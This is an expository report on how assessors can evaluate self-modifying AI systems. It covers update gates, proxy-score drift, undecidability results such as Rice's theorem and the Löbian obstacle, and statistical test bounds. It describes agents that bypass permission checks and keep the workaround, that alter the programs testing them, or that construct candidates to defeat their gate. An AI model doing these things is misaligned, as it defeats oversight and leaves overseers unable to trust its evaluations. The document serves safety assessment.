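# Evaluating self-modifying AI systems when a property cannot be determined

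## Self-modifying systems and the ways a property can stay undetermined

A self-modifying AI system is one that changes its own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights, or that helps build its successor. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds.) A few years ago, a company would typically train a model, freeze it and release it, so what an evaluator learned about it was still true months later. Many current systems keep notes on past tasks, write new tools, or do research for the company that is training the next model.

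Developers, regulators and customers ask assessors whether a self-modifying system has some property. A property is a precise claim about behaviour or capability, such as "it refuses requests for help with nerve agents" or "it cannot copy itself to another server". Sometimes assessors evaluate the system but can neither confirm nor refute the claim, which leaves the property undetermined.

The research literature mostly uses other names for self-modifying systems. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, call an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions or feedback update some stored state that shapes what it does later. A program that only looks things up in a fixed library falls outside that definition. "Recursive self-improvement" is a stronger notion, in which each improvement helps produce further ones. Self-modification does not require improvement.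 *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy whose lowest level covers systems that alter their own code without necessarily getting better at anything; the example is a computer virus that keeps rewriting itself. Assessors have to work with this weaker notion because a change that adds no capability can still remove a safeguard.

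### What can change

The shallowest changes are to prompts and memory. A prompt is text that a model reads before it starts a task, and memory is whatever it saves and reads back later. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that notices it keeps submitting untested patches and adds an instruction to its own prompt to run tests before every submission. This counts as a modification because the instruction persists and carries over to later tasks, unlike a reminder that the agent uses for one submission and then drops. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes a similar use of memory in a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet. After each task, the system keeps, edits or deletes entries in a store of hints and code fragments, and it gives the relevant ones to an unchanged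 model next time.

A self-modifying system may also change its tools and workflow code. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a file editor, and workflow code determines which model or tool acts when and which checks apply. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "Evolution Agent" that reads the records of earlier runs and revises the conditions under which later agents work. It may clarify a tool description or add a check. It may also change a permission rule so that the next version can do things without the permission its predecessor needed.

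A system can also change its weights. This normally takes a training run, and in some systems the model writes its own training material. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model with 27 billion weights edit them directly by writing code that replaced some of the numbers. Changes to weights are the hardest to review because altered numbers can't simply be read, as a sentence added to a prompt can, and their effects can reach well beyond the tasks that led to the edit.

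The largest change is a whole new model built with the current one's help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems can take over parts of each. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports the AI company Anthropic's own estimate for August 2026, in which its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development activities, doing most of the work under human supervision, and none of the activities was fully autonomous. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement like this can run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers together, without any one AI editing its own code. A mistake the current model makes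 in preparing training data can still end up in its successor.

This order, from prompts to successors, follows how much of the system a change replaces, but it is a poor guide to danger. A one-line edit to a permission rule can matter more than a weight edit that fixes some arithmetic. Other schemes, such as the five-level scale reported in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, rank systems by how far they direct their own improvement. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish how long a change lasts, what the system can change, and how much of the loop runs without outside intervention. These need not rise together. An agent may edit its notes unsupervised, while a far deeper change to the weights requires a person's approval.

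Systems at each level also differ in whether the procedure that produces the changes can itself change. The system in *EvoAgent* (2026) accumulates memories and skills, but its weights, tools and update rules stay fixed, so the paper does not claim recursive self-improvement. A more ambitious variant of Pu and colleagues' coding agent maintains rules for picking its own training examples and also rewrites the method it uses to revise those rules. An assessor who has studied how the old method behaves then has to ask the same questions about the new one.

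### One version and the next

A version is the exact state of the system that an assessor examined, including model, code, prompts, memory and tools. Chen and colleagues write the state of an agent at step t as

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ),

where Θ stands for the model's weights and other model-side state, M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for workflow. An accepted update turns Aₜ into Aₜ₊₁. Changing any one of the four gives a different version, even if the product keeps its name.

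To apply test results for Aₜ to Aₜ₊₁, the assessor must also assume that the update leaves the property unchanged. This assumption is sometimes easy to defend, as when the update only corrects a spelling in the agent's notes. Often it is not, because the agent's parts interact. Chen and colleagues observe that the same text can be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once the agent has turned it into a workflow rule. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One retains nothing afterwards, so the failure ends there. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, later versions use it, and a model trained on their work may inherit the shortcut. The old tests may also miss what the new version does. For example, tests for skipped permission checks will report no problem if the agent has since learned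 to alter the program that runs them.

Assessors therefore have to distinguish claims about a single version from claims about the whole sequence of versions, most of which do not exist yet. An assessor can test "this version refuses this request" now. "The system never loses this refusal" is refuted by one bad version, but good results from any number of versions cannot confirm it unless the assessor has a separate argument about which changes are possible or limits the claim to a stated period. Pu and colleagues require every version within such a period to pass, so an agent that discloses confidential data at an intermediate version fails even if it passes the same check at the start and at the end.

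Small risks per update also add up, so even a strong assurance about the next update may not hold over the next hundred. Suppose each update independently has a 1% chance of breaking the refusal, and nothing repairs it. The chance that the refusal is still intact after 100 updates is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Drift is a gradual change in a property over many modifications, each of which may look harmless. Suppose a system refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and its developer allows any update that lowers this rate by no more than one percentage point. Forty updates that each lower it by half a point would all be allowed, and the system would then refuse only 78%. Comparing each version with the original, rather than only with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the decline early. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists as an open question whether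 a self-improvement loop can preserve a safety property from cycle to cycle when no human is involved in its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

### Gates and proxy scores

The usual defence is a gate, a check that accepts or rejects each proposed modification. The gate can be a set of tests, a second model acting as reviewer, or a person. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a gate that accepts a change only if it fixes the tasks that went wrong and does not make the agent worse on a separate set of held-back tasks.

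*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) exactly defines two properties of a good gate, soundness and completeness. A gate is sound if it never accepts a modification it should reject, and complete if it never rejects one it should accept. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but achieving both is difficult. Where a bad update could do serious harm, most people would give up some completeness, losing a few real improvements, to keep the gate sound.

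Both definitions depend on what the gate "should" accept, which a machine can rarely measure directly. The assessor may care whether a program works or an agent stays honest, but the gate relies on a proxy score, a measurable stand-in. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, mention a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass, where the tests are a proxy for a working program. A gate can be sound and complete with respect to the proxy and still let through updates that make the program worse. A time limit is enough to cause this. If a benchmark marks every slow answer as wrong, an update that replaces several slow, correct answers with one quick, correct answer will raise the score while reducing the number of correct answers.

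### Six reasons for an undetermined result

*No general procedure exists.* Some questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every instance of them correctly. For example, nobody can build a tool that takes any modification and always reports correctly whether the modified agent will ever delete a user's files. A narrower question may be tractable, such as whether one particular agent will delete files within a time limit, given a short list of permitted changes.

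*A procedure exists but takes too long to run.* An evaluator could in principle check an agent's reply to every possible 100-character message made of letters and spaces, but there are about 10¹⁴³ such messages. More computing time solves the problem when the shortfall is modest, such as a factor of ten. When the shortfall is this large, the evaluator needs a more efficient method or a narrower question.

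*There are too few tests.* If an agent refuses a dangerous request in all 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. That figure is an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence. This is the only case where running more of the same tests reliably works, but if no failures are seen, cutting the bound to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many trials.

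*The test does not measure what it should.* An assessor who wants to know whether an agent respects permission rules might give it 1,000 tasks that require no permission. Running 10,000 such tasks would measure the agent's performance on them more precisely, but still wouldn't show whether it respects the rules. The same problem arises when a test has become too easy to register further gains (saturation), or when the model detects signs that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). More effort helps only if it goes into designing a better test, and for some properties nobody yet knows what that test would look like.

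*The assessor lacks access.* An outside evaluator with only a chat window cannot tell whether last week's change in behaviour came from new weights, a new prompt or a new memory. Such limited access is normal for the most advanced systems. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that outsiders can observe self-improvement work inside the leading companies only through what the companies publish. Chan and colleagues expect that commercial sensitivity may restrict some measurements to a few parties, such as auditors or government officials. Evaluators can do little about this by working more carefully, but a contract, a law or a decision by the developer can quickly give them access. An engineer inside the company may already know the property well.

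*The system has changed since the test.* If an agent rewrites its memory every night and an assessment takes two weeks, the agent will have changed fourteen times by the time the results are ready. Retesting can determine the property only if it finishes before the next change, so the assessor may need to freeze the system temporarily or show that the nightly memory edits cannot affect the property.

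These causes also make one another worse. Suppose the assessor of the nightly-changing agent can run 50 tests of each version. Even if the agent passes all 50, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%. Pooling the fortnight's 700 tests would lower the bound to roughly 0.4%, but pooling assumes that the failure rate has not changed from one night to the next, and the assessor was trying to find out whether it had.

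## Proofs about what no verifier can decide

More tests, better access and faster retesting would settle many questions about self-modifying systems. Some would stay open because no program can answer every instance of them. The basic result is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program does, such as never deleting a user's files. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly report, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

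The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes or runs forever. Suppose a tool could always determine whether an agent will ever delete a file. To find out whether some program X finishes, someone could write an agent that runs X in isolation and then deletes a file if X finishes. The tool's answer for this agent would show whether X finishes, which contradicts Turing's result, so the tool cannot exist.

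In this example, anyone who runs the agent for long enough will see it delete a file if it ever does, but no amount of waiting will confirm that it never will. To confirm that, a tester has to reason about the code, and any fixed method of reasoning will fail on some programs.

### A candidate that defeats its gate

Moser and colleagues apply this kind of argument to gates. They treat an agent as a program. A model's weights and the code around them form a finite string of bits, so each agent corresponds to a number p. Given an input x, agent p either outputs φₚ(x) or runs forever. Each agent also has a true score J(p), which measures what the assessor cares about and may be impossible to compute. The gate V receives the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, and it must always finish and output 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it.

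The main proof uses a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if the agent p, given the input 0, finishes and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A replacement q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). Theorem 1 is that no gate can be both sound and complete for this score, meaning that no gate can accept all the improvements and nothing else.

To prove it, assume that such a perfect gate V exists, and let the current agent p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Then write a replacement q that contains a copy of the gate. Given the input 0, q runs the gate on the pair (p, q), which is the very decision the gate has to make about q, and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

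φ_q(0) = 0 if V(p, q) = 1, and φ_q(0) = 1 if V(p, q) = 0.

The assumption fails whether the gate accepts or rejects q. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than p, so the gate is not complete.

The only delicate step is making q refer to its own code, which Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. For any mechanical way of turning one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Here the transformation takes any program e and returns a program that runs V(p, e) and does the opposite. The theorem therefore gives a program q that behaves like a program that runs V(p, q) and does the opposite.

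The same proof works for any score that depends only on an agent's behaviour and takes at least two values, one better than the other. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a single gate this nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof also gives an explicit method for constructing the candidate that beats a given gate. They have checked their three main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

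They present the candidate as a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, where an agent learns what its evaluator rewards and optimises for that. In a real pipeline, an agent could learn to predict the gate by querying it, watching which updates it accepts or reading leaked reviewer comments. But the parallel is loose. A coding agent that hard-codes the expected answers to visible tests is exploiting a poor proxy score, and it could succeed even if it were easy to decide whether its program worked. Theorem 1 applies to a gate designed to track the true score, so using a better proxy does not avoid the problem.

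### Search, randomness, secrecy and memory

Finding one improvement in a list of proposed updates requires less than a verdict on every update, but it is also impossible in general. Moser and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that no program can always return an improvement when the list contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the proposals.

The proof uses a generator that first proposes a candidate q and then proposes only copies of the current agent p. The candidate q runs the searcher on this same list and checks the result. If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the searcher has picked wrongly. If the searcher picks a copy of p or reports that it found nothing, then q outputs 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

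Real gates are often less predictable than the gate in these proofs. A reward model (a model trained to score outputs) may involve chance, and the company may keep it secret from the agent. Theorem 1 also rules out a gate that flips coins, always finishes, and makes the wrong decision at most a third of the time on any update. Because such a gate always finishes, only finitely many sequences of coin flips are possible for a given update. An ordinary program could therefore run the gate on every sequence, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate with no randomness, which contradicts Theorem 1.

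Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an agent to construct the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists, so the gate cannot be right about every possible update. Secrecy can still be useful, since a developer usually cares about the updates that an agent is likely to propose. It tends to become less effective over time because each accepted or rejected update gives the agent some information about the gate. Giving the gate a memory of earlier decisions does not make it right about every update either, because in any given memory state it behaves like a fixed program with its own defeating candidate.

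The theorems do not cover gates that consult a person, because a person is not a program that always halts with an answer. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to ground some decisions in something outside the automated loop. The theorems do not prove that the person must sometimes fail, but they also give no reason to think that the person will decide correctly.

### What time limits restore

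Theorem 3 recovers both guarantees by adding limits. The developer fixes how long each agent may run during evaluation, how many proposals the gate considers, and how long the generator may spend on each one. The gate scores the current agent and then each proposal within the time limit, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current agent. If none does, it reports that it found no improvement.

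Suppose the gate considers 20 proposals and allows one minute to generate each and one minute to run it. Including a minute to score the current agent, the whole search takes at most 41 minutes. The trick candidate no longer works, because to do the opposite of the gate's verdict it would have to run the gate inside itself. That could take 41 minutes, and the candidate has only one, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

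The limits can vary with the agent and the proposals, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance. The method also extends to agents that act in an environment over many steps, if the numbers of possible actions and observations are finite, each step has a time limit, and the gate can calculate the exact probability of everything the environment might do. Even an agent that takes 20 steps, with ten possible observations at each, can have 10²⁰ different histories. Nobody has an exact model of how the internet or a company's customers will respond to an agent, so few deployed agents come close to meeting these conditions.

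The guarantees also apply only to the time-limited score, which is a proxy for the true score. With a single task this does little harm, because a replacement that answers correctly within a minute cannot have a lower true score than its predecessor. With several tasks, the true score can fall at every update.

### Ten tasks and five updates

Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows how an agent's true score can fall while a gate keeps accepting its updates. Suppose there are ten tasks and a benchmark gives one point for each correct answer within a minute. The original agent answers all ten correctly but takes 90 seconds over each, so its proxy score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes one of the slow, correct answers fast and makes another of them wrong. The proxy score rises to 1, so the gate accepts the update, while the true score falls to 9. After four more updates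 of the same kind, both scores are 5.

| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This is pure drift. The gate is sound and complete for the proxy, and the example involves no deceptive candidates or undecidable properties. Comparing each version with the original would expose many kinds of drift, but it makes matters worse here because the last version beats the original five points to zero. A statistical error budget over many updates would not help either if it counted only errors in the timed score.

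Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for routine updates and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. With a two-minute limit, the original agent scores 10 and the last version scores 5, so the loss is obvious. If the developer re-evaluated this way after every second update, the first check would catch a fall from 10 to 8. A two-minute limit would still miss the loss of correct answers that take three minutes. It is an open question how fast drift can grow when the agent adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

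### Gates that demand a proof

Theorem 1 rules out only the combination of soundness and completeness, so a developer can keep one and give up the other. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*).

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it can assume about its environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes and penalizes computing time. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. When it finds a valid proof that switching to the rewrite now has higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged, the machine switches.

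"Carrying on unchanged" includes continuing to look for better rewrites, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting for whatever the machine might find later. This is why Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. The machine does not have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

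The guarantee depends on the axioms being consistent and true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes consistency, since contradictory axioms would let the machine prove that any rewrite is good. If an axiom wrongly describes how a customer or another program will react, the machine can produce a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is useful.

To be sound, the machine must pass over improvements that it cannot prove, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. Moser and colleagues show that, for the score in their Theorem 1, any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every update the gate would accept by working through all possible proofs one after another. But no program can list exactly the true improvements, because for each one it would have to establish that the old agent never outputs 1, which may mean establishing that the old agent runs forever. If the gate missed only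 finitely many improvements, a program could add them to the list of accepted updates and so list exactly the true improvements, which is impossible.

Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, people could not do much better than the machine. He also replies that Rice's theorem covers functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. The second reply is reasonable, but a limited number of events can still be too many to reason about. Proofs about the behaviour of large neural networks in open environments are so hard to obtain that the later Darwin Gödel Machine tests its modifications instead of requiring proofs.

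### An agent that has to trust its successor

A proof gate has a further problem when an update replaces the part of the agent that judges proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise this fails, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

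Suppose an agent deletes a backup only after proving that the deletion is harmless, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. To approve the successor without predicting each of its decisions, the agent needs to prove the general statement "if the successor proves that a deletion is harmless, then it is harmless". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives a plain version of Löb's theorem, in which a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement. The general statement expresses this trust for every deletion, so an agent that could prove it could also prove every deletion harmless, including the harmful ones. If the agent's axioms are true, it therefore cannot prove the general statement, and it cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does.

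An agent can approve a single decision by its successor more easily than it can approve all of the successor's decisions in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) draws this distinction and adds that the agent cannot even affirm that its own reasoning was sound before the modification. One way around the problem is to forbid the agent from rewriting certain parts of its code. The agent could also approve a successor with weaker axioms than its own, but each successor in a long line could then prove less than the one before.

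Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that leave out some of the assumptions Löb's theorem requires. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain idealised agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves, provided the environment rewards an agent for what it does and not for how it works inside. They describe these results as preliminary and a long way from practical advice.

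For an assessor, the Löbian obstacle mainly limits one kind of evidence, a system's own proof that its successor will always reason correctly. It does not affect a gate that runs tests. The positive results are just as narrow, since an agent with no incentive to change itself can still produce a worse successor through a bug or a mistake in the training data.

### The claim that safe general AI is unverifiable

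In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from theorems like Rice's. He argues that an algorithm can give a lasting safety guarantee only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and that it could certify a general, self-modifying AI for a single moment at most.

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that takes any program and returns its next version. A program and its next version agree about a safety property if both have it or both lack it. Under certain conditions this agreement is itself a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. The argument is correct up to this point. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe,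 even when the current one is known to be.

This inference fails on the paper's own example. In that example, the property is "finishes on every input", and each update keeps the program's response to the input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. No program has the property after such an update, so anyone who knows the update rule can correctly predict that the next version will lack it. Whether the current version has the property is undecidable, but the inference assumed that this was already known.

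The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose the property is "finishes task 0", and each update makes the agent treat task 0 as it used to treat task 1. The updated agent then finishes task 0 only if the current version finishes task 1. Knowing that the current version finishes task 0 doesn't help determine this, and no algorithm can determine it for every program. So whether safety can be predicted across an update depends on what the update rule allows.

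Some update rules allow endless change and still preserve a property. For example, an agent might be allowed to rewrite anything except a small program that checks all its emails and blocks any containing a 16-digit number. If the agent cannot alter or bypass this filter, it will never email a 16-digit number, however much it changes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted modifications can take a system outside the theorem's scope, but that doing so reduces its capacity for self-improvement. Such a system is no longer fully general by the paper's definition, so the supposed choice between safety and generality depends partly on what "general" means.

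The paper also argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The formal version assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, on the grounds that a supervisor must be powerful enough to represent the behaviour it audits. But a program can be able to represent any computation without changing its own code. A developer could freeze the supervisor, which would break the regress as the paper states it. The frozen supervisor still couldn't judge every possible program, but it might only have to judge the next update, and it could require a proof with that update, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

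Another result in the paper is about checkers that look only at how a system behaves on a finite set of inputs. For any such checker that passes systems with no errors on those inputs, there is a sequence of versions that all pass but misbehave on other inputs. This is true, and it is a real limit on testing from the outside. But a checker that also reads code need not be limited in this way, contrary to the paper's claim that any checker that finishes must be. For example, if a program ignores its input and always prints "no", a checker can tell from the code what the program does on infinitely many inputs.

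The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that whether a particular system ever falls into the gap is an empirical question that no theorem about all systems can settle.

### Finite machines and systems built to be checked

The theorems assume programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers don't have to build arbitrary AIs. Developers can start from components proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which gives them an unlimited range of systems with that property.

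Melo and colleagues give the example of a model with a filter on its output. A judge program checks each answer, and if the answer fails the check, the system returns a harmless default instead. This guarantees that every answer the system returns passes the check, although somebody still has to write a judge that captures what people want. The judge also can't check an answer until the model finishes, so they want every system to have a built-in stopping point. A language model that always stops after a fixed number of steps may no longer be guaranteed to stop when a developer runs it in a loop as an agent.

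A guarantee that a program stops makes its other behavioural properties decidable if its inputs are also limited in length. The suggestion that the guarantee is enough by itself goes too far. Consider a program that takes a number n of any size, runs another program X for n steps, and prints a forbidden word if X has finished by then. It stops on every input, but to know whether it ever prints the forbidden word, we would have to know whether X ever finishes.

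With finite inputs and memory, the questions become decidable in principle, because an assessor could list every state the machine can be in and see where each one leads. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually hopeless in practice, because a machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states and checking it this way takes a much larger machine. They suggest designing systems so that the number of states to check is closer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ states would take a million computers, each checking a billion states a second, about 38 years.

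Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection to relying on finiteness. A self-modifying system may end up on hardware that nobody has examined, so the guarantee has to cover every finite configuration. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in a 1950 paper that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures. The objection applies if the system can acquire computing power without limit. If the developer caps its hardware at a known size, only finitely many configurations remain, and the problem is again decidable but enormous.

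### Decidable but too expensive

Computer scientists classify decidable problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) studies a problem that an AI system might face when it checks its own understanding of its instructions. For example, the system might be given the rules "be helpful", "be honest" and "protect privacy", where each key term has two possible meanings. "Helpful" might mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" might mean never stating falsehoods or also correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" might mean not sharing data externally or not recording conversations.

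Young adds two constraints. If "helpful" means doing what users ask, the system needs a record of the conversation, which rules out the stricter meaning of "privacy". If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, the system may have to go against what users ask, so "helpful" must mean serving their best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints.

With n ambiguous terms there are 2ⁿ combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would get through 40 terms in about 18 minutes, but 100 terms would take roughly 40 trillion years. Young proves that deciding whether any consistent combination exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution is therefore easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most experts believe none exists. The problem is still decidable, because trying every combination always gives the right answer eventually.

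Young suggests using this to test companies' claims, arguing that a system that answers within seconds while following a complex set of rules cannot have fully verified its interpretation of them. The proof doesn't establish this, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and many individual cases are easy, as the three-rule example shows. Young's answer is that safety depends on the hardest cases because attackers look for them. They do, but a quick reply doesn't show that the case at hand was a hard one. Even a complete check wouldn't establish that the system had understood its instructions correctly. The five consistent readings in the example differ on whether the system may record conversations, and only the people who wrote the rules can say which reading they meant. Young conjectures that checking whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter is harder still.

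The difficulty of some decidable problems grows much faster than this. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They ask whether a given network accepts any input at all, which is like asking whether an alarm can ever go off. The problem is decidable, but in the worst case the memory needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the network. For some networks of size N, the shortest accepted input has a length of roughly 2 to the power 2^N. With N = 10, this would be about 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Real models take far shorter inputs, and a limit on input length removes these extreme cases but still leaves too many inputs to try one by one.

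Useful tools often exist despite hardness results like these. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) surveys the limits on verification and notes that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. The 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues that proved this also introduced a solver for checking such networks. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but stresses that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

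If a check would take 40 trillion years, an assessor can narrow the question, for example by limiting the number of interacting rules. If no general procedure exists, the assessor can look for a proof that works for this particular system, or ask the developer to restrict the system enough that a general procedure does exist.

### Citing an undecidability theorem in an assessment

Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions, so Rice's theorem does not show that a property of one particular version is undecidable. "Will this version ever delete a file?" is a single yes-or-no question. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, but the assessor still has to find out which.

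A single claim can be true but unprovable from a given set of axioms. Showing that it is unprovable requires a separate proof. An assessor who has spent a month failing to prove that an agent respects its permission rules can report the method and the effort, but has no grounds for reporting that a proof is impossible.

An assessor can use the theorems to reject some claims without running any tests. Suppose a vendor offers an automatic gate for updates to any agent, with no limit on what the agents can do. The vendor promises that the gate always finishes, never accepts a change that makes an agent worse at its real job, and never rejects one that makes it better. By Theorem 1, at least one of these promises is false, so the assessor can ask which one the vendor would give up. If the vendor answers that the gate sometimes rejects good updates, the product may still be respectable. A vendor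 who says the gate only measures performance within a time limit should explain how often they re-evaluate with a longer one.

An undecidability theorem is not evidence that a particular system is dangerous. Rice's theorem is about the class of all programs, harmless and harmful alike. It also stops being an obstacle once the developer has restricted the system enough. If an agent can edit only its notes, and a fixed program is meant to block every attempt to delete a file, the assessor can find out whether the agent could delete one by examining that program and looking for ways around it.

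## Statistical bounds from a limited number of tests

For most deployed agents, no proof of safety exists, so assessors usually run the agent many times and count its failures. An agent can pass by luck if the tasks it would have failed never come up. Statistics can put a limit on how much of a good result could be due to luck.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent fails at a true rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor rules out any failure rate that would make a clean record very unlikely, which by convention means a probability of 5% or less:

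(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a given rate:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so 299 trials without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 such trials, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

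The 95% confidence level describes the test method. If an agent's true failure rate is 1% or more, it has at most a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. This doesn't mean that an agent with no failures in 299 trials has a 95% chance of having a true failure rate below 1%. That chance also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the tests.

The upper bound on the failure rate never reaches zero, so trials can support the claim that a system fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, but not the claim that it never fails. Even a low bound can allow a lot of harm. An agent that handles a million requests a year and fails on just under 1% of them will fail almost 10,000 times.

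### Concluding that a capability is absent

The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as copy itself to another server. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) points out that evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it can't.

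They treat the question as a one-sided test. The evaluator picks a threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the model's successes, k. The evaluator assumes that the true success rate is at least p₀, and rejects this assumption only if k or fewer successes would then be improbable. With p₀ = 1% and no successes, rejecting it again takes 299 trials. If the evaluator wants to allow one success, the number rises to 473.

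A model can fail this test and still be below the threshold. Suppose its true success rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level. The chance of no successes in 299 trials is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%, so the evaluator will usually see at least one and be unable to conclude that the model is below the threshold. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of no successes rises to 74%. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. An evaluator who wants a high chance of clearing a safe model has to run more trials and allow a few successes.

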